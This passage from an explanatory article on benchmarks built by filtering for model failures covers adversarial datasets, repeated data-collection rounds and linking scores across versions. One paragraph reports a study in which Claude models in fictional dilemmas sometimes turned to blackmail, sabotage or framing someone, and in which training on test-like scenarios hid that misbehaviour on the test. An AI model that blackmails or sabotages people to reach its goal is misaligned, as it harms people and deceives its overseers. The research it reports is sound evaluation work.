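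The models shared many failures, however. Baldini and colleagues did not use a fourth model, ALBERT, to filter the questions. It scored 95.7% on the original benchmark but only 68.9% on the new one, about the same as RoBERTa. All four models had learned the task from the same datasets, so they probably had more weak points in common than unrelated models would. ELECTRA scored 33.8%, so it clearly also had many weak points of its own.

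### Failures that belong to large models

For Vibe-Eval's hard set, Reka's staff wrote prompts that Reka Core got wrong. Padlewski and colleagues found a "nontrivial subset" of these prompts that Core, Claude Opus, Gemini Pro 1.5 and GPT-4V all failed but that were solved by two much smaller models, Reka Edge (7 billion parameters) and Idefics-2 (8 billion).

In one of these prompts, a person sitting on a giant teddy bear asks what colour their hat is. Core and GPT-4V answered black, and Claude Opus found no people in the picture. Reka Edge and Idefics-2 correctly answered blue. Another prompt shows a graph comparing three methods, labelled "audiovisual", "visual" and "chance", and asks for a ranking from best to worst. The curve labelled "chance" is the best. The large models ranked it last, where anyone who didn't look closely would expect it to be, while the two small ones ranked all three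 correctly.

Padlewski and colleagues speculate that large models rely too much on language and too little on the picture. The graph example fits that explanation well, but the hat example fits it less clearly. Luck may also explain some of the results, because several small models attempting 100 hard prompts are likely to guess a few correctly. The paper doesn't say how many prompts the small models got right and the large models got wrong.

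The scores offer a little more evidence. LLaVA 1.6 34B, an open-weight model, ranked eighth on the normal set but fourth on the hard set. In the human ratings, it rose from ninth to sixth. The hard-set scores are too close together for its exact rank to mean much, but its rank rose on both measures.

A panel of large models doesn't solve the coverage problem if large models share a weakness that small ones lack. The graph in the graph prompt is easy to read, but all four models would then fail the prompt, and the builder would reasonably conclude that it was very hard. The prompt tests whether a model answers from the picture rather than from its expectations. That is worth testing, but it is a different skill from reading difficult graphs.

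### Weak points that many models share

In *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found much more overlap between models. They asked GPT-4 to describe the patterns in its errors on 189 questions. After human feedback, they settled on eight patterns, such as manipulating letters within words and answering questions about things that don't exist. GPT-4 then wrote new questions for each pattern, and the researchers kept 1,835 of them.

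GPT-4 answered 45% of these questions correctly. GPT-4o scored 32%, Claude 3 Sonnet 24% and Llama 3 70B 23%, so GPT-4's weak points were hard for the other models too. No model scored above 12% on the letter questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how language models split text into tokens.

This differs from an ordinary failure filter in one important way. The researchers selected kinds of question that GPT-4 found hard, but they didn't drop individual questions because GPT-4 had solved them. GPT-4 could therefore come first on a test built from its own weaknesses. (It also helped people write the reference answers and graded the other models, which may have widened its lead.)

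### What writers stop asking about

The best direct evidence on coverage comes from an experiment with human writers. For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Each writer saw the opening of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and highlighted the answers in the text. The researchers randomly assigned writers to three groups. One tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model involved. All writers received the same base pay, and those in the first two groups earned 15 cents more for each question that fooled the model.

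The researchers then made three sets of questions for each model. For BERT, the first set contained only questions it had answered incorrectly. The second was a random selection of questions by the same writers, including some that BERT had answered correctly. The third contained ordinary questions. Each article had the same number of questions in all three sets. The table shows how often different opening words appeared in a sample of 1,130 questions from each set.

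| First word | Ordinary questions | Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | Written to fool BERT and did |
|---|---|---|---|
| when | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| what | 416 | 492 | 587 |

Writers who were trying to fool BERT asked fewer questions about dates, and keeping only their successful attempts halved the number that remained. The ELECTRA sets show the same decline, from 223 date questions to 157 and then 86. Writers were assigned to groups at random, so the method must have caused the first drop. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at dates and that writers noticed. A test made only of successful attempts would have about a third as many date questions as an ordinary one, even though people would still want answers to such questions.

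### Training on questions that fooled a model

The experiment was mainly meant to compare the sets as training data. Models trained on questions written to fool a model usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, for instance, scored six to ten points higher than when it was trained on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions, and on six of those nine it did better by more than ten points.

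After training on ordinary questions, BERT answered 35% of a set of biomedical questions exactly right. It scored 30% after training on a random selection of the questions people wrote to try to fool it, and 23.5% after training on only the questions that did fool it. Models trained on the random selection generally did better than those trained only on questions that had fooled a model, so discarding the questions a model could answer made the training data worse.

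*Models in the Loop*, also from 2021, reports a more favourable result. Training on adversarial data improved scores on adversarial tests and on text from new subject areas, and lowered scores on the standard test only slightly.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped after too few rounds. A single round of questions covers one model's weak points. If the developer trains the model on those questions and asks writers to fool the new version, the writers have to look for different weak points. After many rounds, the questions might cover most of the task.

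The researchers used only ten passages, from old books about subjects such as sound and yellow fever, to make many rounds affordable. Crowdworkers wrote statements and labelled whether each one followed from the passage. They completed 20 rounds of 550 statements for each of three methods: writing with no model, writing against a fixed model, and writing against a model retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a model on each method's statements and tested it on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without using a model.

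Ordinary statements produced the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, adversarial statements, written against the updated model, produced 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than ordinary ones, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements also had a more varied vocabulary and were less like one another, the opposite of what the coverage argument predicts. The benefit carried over to ALBERT, a different model, which scored 85.8% with adversarial statements and 83.1% with ordinary ones.

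But the advantage held only for the same ten passages. On two outside datasets, the three methods gave similar results. Wallace and colleagues also kept every statement whose label other workers confirmed, whether or not it had fooled the model. Their data therefore resembles the random selection in the earlier experiment more than a set built only from a model's failures. Their results support updating the model that writers work against, but not discarding the questions that the model solves.

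### Why training results transfer only partly to tests

A gap in coverage can do more damage in a test than in a training set. A model has usually learned a good deal before it starts on a training set, so it may still be able to answer questions about dates if the set leaves them out, but a test without such questions gives no information about whether it can.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of hard, varied examples may be difficult for a model to learn from, which could explain the slow start in their experiment. The same examples might still make an excellent test, so poor results from training on failures are only weak evidence that the failures would make a poor test. The counts of question types are stronger evidence because they describe the questions themselves.

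### Repairing the failures without improving the skill

Training on the failure-mined set itself causes a different problem. If a developer tunes the model on the 50 stacked-bar prompts, the model may learn those particular charts, or a trick that works on them, and still be bad at stacked bars. Its score would then rise, and the set would no longer show the weakness.

To test how far such tuning spreads, Chen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on 500 of the questions built from GPT-4's error patterns and tested it on another 1,000. Its accuracy rose from 7.4% to 10.4%, a net gain of 30 questions. Of these, 25 came from a single pattern, questions about things that don't exist. The model got slightly worse on four of the other seven patterns. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the overall gain shrank to two percentage points, and without the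 questions about nonexistent things, accuracy fell. A larger model and training set might have done better.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a safety test that puts a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone, as Claude 4 had sometimes done. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in them. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons. But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it hides the problem on the test while doing little to solve it.

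Training on about a tenth as much data of a very different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test. The resulting model also did better on the audit. The difference showed up in released models too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained partly on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

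Anthropic's researchers still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). In that case, fixing the failures is the whole task. Direct training becomes a problem when the failures are a sample of a broader weakness.

Repeated repairs can also make a model worse. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically fine-tunes small language models. Their performance typically improved for the first two to four rounds, then declined as the models overfitted to narrower and narrower slices of data.

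### When a set needn't be representative

Most of this matters less to a developer looking for faults to fix. It already knows that its model reads single values well, so 600 prompts confirming this would waste its time. Bowman and Dahl accept that test sets aimed at particular kinds of failure can help with diagnosis, but they object to using them as broad benchmarks that set priorities for a whole field.

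The reply holds as long as the developer describes the set accurately. "Image prompts that Reka Core failed in early 2024" is a fair description of Vibe-Eval's hard set, but "visual understanding" isn't. Vibe-Eval's normal set is a useful check because its writers had no instructions about difficulty or category. A model that improves on the hard prompts and gets worse on the normal ones has probably lost an ability that people use.

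Even a diagnostic set should cover more than one fault. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for failures that alternates between trying new topics and varying questions the model has already failed. The paper suggests a score for such a search that counts the failures of each kind up to a cap, then adds the counts. With a cap of ten, the chart example's 12, 30 and 50 failures would score 30 points. Another stacked-bar failure would add nothing, but the first failure of a new kind would add a point. The method also compares failures with similar questions the model got right, to find where a weakness stops. To do this, a builder has to save some of the solved questions.

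### Quotas, control sets and held-out failures

The simplest remedy is a quota for each sub-skill, but this takes many more prompts if every question must also be one the model fails. To collect 100 failures in the proportions of the chart pool, the laboratory would need about 3,000 single-value prompts, 300 line comparisons and 20 stacked bars, compared with about 1,100 prompts in total without quotas.

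Also, if 1% of prompts are faulty and the model fails nearly all of those, about half of the extra single-value failures would be faulty questions. It is better to fill an easy sub-skill's quota with ordinary questions, even though the filter model can answer most of them.

An unselected control set does this automatically. A random sample of 200 prompts from the chart pool would include about 120 single-value prompts. The old version would fail two or three of them and the new one about 14, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the laboratory would have to report each sub-skill separately, because the overall four-point drop could easily be noise in a sample of 200.

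The laboratory can also keep some of the failures out of training to detect overfitting. If the tuned model improves on the failures it trained on but not on the held-out ones, it has learned only those questions. If it improves on both but gets worse on the control set, the repair worked but damaged something else. In each case, the laboratory should compare the tuned model with a new run of the old one.

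A random split may make the test too easy, because failures often come in near-copies. If one version of a stacked-bar question goes into training and another is held out, the held-out score will rise even if the model has learned little. The laboratory should keep all questions about one chart on the same side of the split, and preferably hold out some whole subject areas, as Chen and colleagues did.

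Near-copies are also a risk when a developer generates extra training examples from a failure. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) found that a model asked to write new examples from one failed case tends to change the wording and keep everything else. Its remedy is to record the cause of the failure separately from the case. For example, an agent asked to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on Spotify missed one because it read only the first page of results. Later it accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. A developer who has recorded the cause as an incomplete search can hold out the Venmo task and test whether a repair based on the Spotify task works there.

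## How long the difficulty lasts and whether versions can be compared

A benchmark built from a model's failures gets easier as developers fix those failures and release better models. On SEAL-0, the core set of SealQA, the top score tripled after GPT-5 came out. From 2018 onwards, researchers filtered a series of language tests again with newer models, as builders who favour failure filters often suggest. This made the tests hard again, but each time it also changed what the scores meant.

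### SWAG and HellaSwag

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, released 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One begins with a woman taking a seat at a piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The researchers filtered the wrong answers instead of whole questions:

1. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each scene.
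2. The researchers trained a group of small classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily with ones that were harder to spot.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with new random splits until the classifiers did little better than guessing.
5. People checked the results and threw out gibberish and any machine-written ending that seemed better than the real one.

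When SWAG came out in August 2018, the best model scored 59.2%, and five people voting together scored 88%. Two months later, *BERT* (2018) reported a score of 86.3% for the new BERT model. By 2019, RoBERTa had reached 89.9%, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019).

BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained and tested it on the endings without the scenes, and it still scored 74.8%. When they kept the scenes but shuffled the words in each ending, its score fell by less than ten points. The filter had left in clues that an ending was machine-written because its small classifiers had missed them.

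Filtering again with BERT didn't solve the problem by itself. BERT's accuracy on the old model's endings never fell below about 75%, because even the most convincing ones were recognisable. The researchers also needed a better writer, and they used OpenAI's first GPT model. With GPT writing the endings and BERT-Large filtering them, they built HellaSwag, which has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. (BERT-Large was still the best model tested, even though it had done the filtering.)

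Zellers and colleagues also tried to estimate how difficult the test would remain for stronger models. On the how-to questions, they filtered with the smaller BERT-Base and tested BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%, compared with about 41% when they filtered with it instead. Any benchmark builder can run the same check by filtering with last year's model and testing this year's.

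Their longer forecast was much too cautious. They extrapolated from the computing power used to train existing models and estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved. A year later, the best score was 85.6%, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which closed about four-fifths of the gap to human performance. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 95.3%, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024).

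By then HellaSwag had developed the same fault as SWAG, because a filter can remove only the clues that its own model can detect, and later models can detect more. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 10,042 questions that most people use for testing. It flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The researchers then removed the scenes or replaced them with filler text, and about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. Some of those answers were wrong both times, but a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was right both times on 60% of the questions.

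### ANLI's three rounds

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, designed their dataset, ANLI, to be renewed. Crowdworkers read a passage and wrote a statement that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, as instructed. They kept writing statements until the model chose the wrong label or they ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the label. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and had people try to fool that one.

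| Round | Filter model | Training data | Confirmed failures, share of all statements | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | the same, plus a fact-checking dataset and round 1 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models | the same, plus round 2 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The third round drew on news, fiction and other texts as well as Wikipedia. On Wikipedia passages alone, the failure rate fell again, to 6.9%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average. Writers could still find failures as the models improved, but the work per confirmed failure rose from about 200 seconds in the first round to 340 on the Wikipedia passages in the third.

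ANLI lasted longer than SWAG. At release, the best model scored 48.3% on ANLI's third round, where guessing would score 33%. In 2020, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing when given only a few examples. In April 2021, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues reported in *Dynabench* that leading models still scored at most about 50% on the second and third rounds. Nie and colleagues planned to collect another round once models improved.

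### Dynabench and the theory of repeated rounds

Dynabench, a website led by researchers at Facebook, turned this into an ongoing service. Visitors wrote examples to fool the current model, other people checked them, and the organisers trained a new model for the next round. It began with four tasks, one of which continued ANLI. For ANLI's fourth round, the organisers used two models with different designs so that the examples would depend less on one model's weaknesses.

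The hate-speech task went through four rounds, and the last model scored 94% on a separate set of diagnostic tests. But Kiela and colleagues saw a risk that progress would be cyclical, with new models losing abilities that older ones had. They argued that keeping the earlier rounds in use would prevent this, because people would eventually find and fix every weakness.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, examined mathematically whether repeated rounds keep improving models. Their basic version works like this:

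1. Developers train a model whose error rate on the current dataset is at most ε.
2. People find the examples, out of everything the task covers, that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures in equal parts with the starting data and the failures from each earlier round. The mixture is the next dataset.
4. After the last round, all the models vote on each answer.

If developers could train perfectly, three rounds would be enough. Each new model would get right every example the earlier models got wrong, so no two models would share a mistake and the majority of the three would always be correct.

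Models with a small error rate can share only a few mistakes. If the starting data represent the task well, the first model fails on at most a fraction ε of the task. Its failures make up half of the second dataset, so the second model can fail on at most 2ε of them, and the two models share mistakes on at most 2ε² of the task. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, that is 0.11%, about a ninth of the limit for a single model.

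Further rounds may add nothing. Shirali and colleagues proved that on some tasks the error can stay at ε²/8 or above, however many rounds there are. The cause is forgetting, in which a new model repeats old failures. If the target error ε is 5%, then after 20 rounds the dataset has 21 equal parts, each making up 4.8% of it. A new model could get one entire set of old failures wrong and still meet the target.

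Wrong labels make this worse. If more than ε of the labels are random, no model can learn them, so they keep appearing among the failures and can soon make up a substantial part of the dataset. Filtering a test raises its share of faulty questions in the same way.

The researchers also simulated the process with small models, 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on SNLI. The error stopped falling before it reached zero, even though a perfect solution existed. A more complicated design, which nests one series of rounds inside another, can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds of data collection.

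These results rest on the generous assumptions that developers always reach the target error rate, people find every kind of failure in proportion, and data are unlimited. Real projects will probably do worse. But Shirali and colleagues proved that progress can stall after three rounds, not that it must. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, data from 20 rounds of writing against an updated model ended up better for training than ordinary data.

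The theory also concerns whether the process produces better models, which is separate from whether the test stays hard. A new round can be difficult for the latest model even if training on earlier rounds has stopped helping.

### What a fixed filter preserves

A builder renewing a test must either keep the old filter or adopt a new one. If the laboratory in the chart example filters every version with the same model, "hard" keeps the same meaning. Scores on different versions are roughly comparable if the questions come from similar pools and the rule for keeping them stays the same. But the test will soon be too easy. If the laboratory switches to its newest model, the test becomes hard again, but for different reasons.

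An old filter is worth keeping even after a builder stops using it for new versions. With it, the builder can repeat the selection, check that the model fails the kept questions and read its responses to find out why it fails them. This is part of what Reka gained by controlling its filter's version. The builder can also make a second set of questions in the same way and keep it private. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably seen the public questions in training.

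In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) tried to build a matching set of new questions for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. TruthfulQA's builders had discarded questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. They then wrote more questions, inspired by the ones that remained, without filtering them. Matching the whole benchmark required the same version of GPT-3, which was no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues used only the unfiltered part and built new questions for one of its categories, misconceptions.

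Even there, the researchers had to show that the old and new questions were equally hard. They needed models trained before TruthfulQA came out, which couldn't have seen it, and few were still accessible. Three such models scored about the same on both sets, and people couldn't pick out the new questions more often than by chance. When the researchers tested 20 newer models, some scored up to 16 points higher on the old, public questions. Nobody can run the same check on the filtered questions without the original filter or a close copy.

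### Why scores from different versions don't join up

The table shows how ANLI scores differ when the filter changes, for three models that Nie and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | Drop from round 1 to round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (filter for round 1) | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 13.9 |
| XLNet (never a filter) | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 19.3 |
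| RoBERTa (filter for rounds 2 and 3) | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 29.4 |

RoBERTa scores 16 points higher than BERT on the first round. But comparing RoBERTa's 44.4% on the third round with BERT's 57.4% on the first could make RoBERTa look like the worse model.

Adding a fixed number of points to every model's third-round score can't correct for the change either, because the drop from the first round to the third varies by model. BERT's score falls by 14 points and RoBERTa's by 29. BERT's drop probably understates the change in difficulty because the first round was already aimed at BERT, and RoBERTa's probably overstates it because the third was aimed at RoBERTa. XLNet's 19-point drop is the best of the three estimates because XLNet wasn't used to filter either round.

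Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers have long accepted this problem. The field's main contest uses a new test set each time, and researchers don't expect a score from 2014 to be comparable with one from 2016. This works for choosing the best system in a given year. To measure progress over several years, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing models on every round, as well as on a good fixed test.

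An old model can be tested on a new version of a benchmark only if someone still has the model. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service to Dynabench that asked developers to submit the model itself instead of its score. The organisers could then run the model on rounds created after its developer submitted it.

### Linking two versions

Suppose the chart laboratory has replaced version 1 of its test with a harder version 2. Its old model scored 80% on version 1, and its new model scores 70% on version 2. The laboratory runs the old model on version 2 and gets 40%, so the new model scores 30 points higher on the same questions.

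That is enough to compare the two models. To continue a chart of past scores, the laboratory might also want to know what the new model would have scored on version 1. It can't just add the 40 points that the old model lost on version 2, because that would raise the new model's score from 70% to 110%. A better method is to apply the formula from item response theory to whole tests instead of single questions. If the discrimination is 1, a model's capability minus a test's difficulty equals ln(score / (1 − score)). For the old model, this difference is 1.39 on version 1 and −0.41 on version 2, so version 2 is harder by about 1.79. For the new model, it is 0.85 on version 2. Adding 1.79 suggests 2.64 on version 1, which is a score of about 93%.

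If the old model is no longer available, the laboratory can use anchor questions, which appear in both versions. Suppose there are 100, and the old model's saved results show that it got 60 right.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Anchor questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | 80% | 40% (re-run) | 60% |
| new | 93% (estimate) | 70% | 84% |

The new model's 24-point lead on the anchors has a margin of error of about 12 points, so 100 questions are enough to show that it is better but not to measure the lead precisely. With 400, the margin would be about 6 points. The laboratory should take its anchors from an unselected control set, not from the old model's failures. It should also keep them private, or later models may learn the answers.

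Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, far fewer than one for every pair of model and benchmark, but they included only models tested on at least four benchmarks, so the tests overlapped enough to connect them. Capability and difficulty affect the scores only through the difference between them, so the scale needed a fixed point, and they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero.

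The formula assumes a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues found cases where this didn't work well. Some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Filtering questions by one model's failures creates a similar exception for that model, so a builder should link versions through several models that weren't used to filter either one.

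Scores near zero also make poor links. BERT scored exactly 0% on ANLI's first round before it trained on the new data, because the test set consisted of its own errors. The formula can't turn a score of 0% into a finite capability. Similarly, Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet.

### What a builder should record

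Later researchers can repeat or correct for a filter only if they know what the builder did. For the chart example, a useful record would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| model identifier | the exact version, not an alias, and where the builder has stored the weights |
| date | the first and last day of the runs |
| settings | prompt, randomness, reasoning effort, output limit, and any tools |
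| number of attempts | one for each question |
| keeping rule | keep the question if the attempt is wrong, with the name and version of the grader |
| pool size | 1,000 questions |
| share kept | 29% after the filter and 25% after the hand check |

The share of candidate questions kept shows how selective the filter was, but it is easy to leave out. Nie and colleagues published their failure rates, which show that writers found confirmed failures less than half as often in the second round as in the first. When people test questions on a live model as they write them, the number of candidates should include abandoned drafts.

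The builder should also save the filter model's response to every question in the pool, including the discarded ones. If a provider withdraws the model, as happened with TruthfulQA's filter, researchers can still use the saved responses to check the original selection or see which questions a different rule would have kept. They can't use them to filter new questions.
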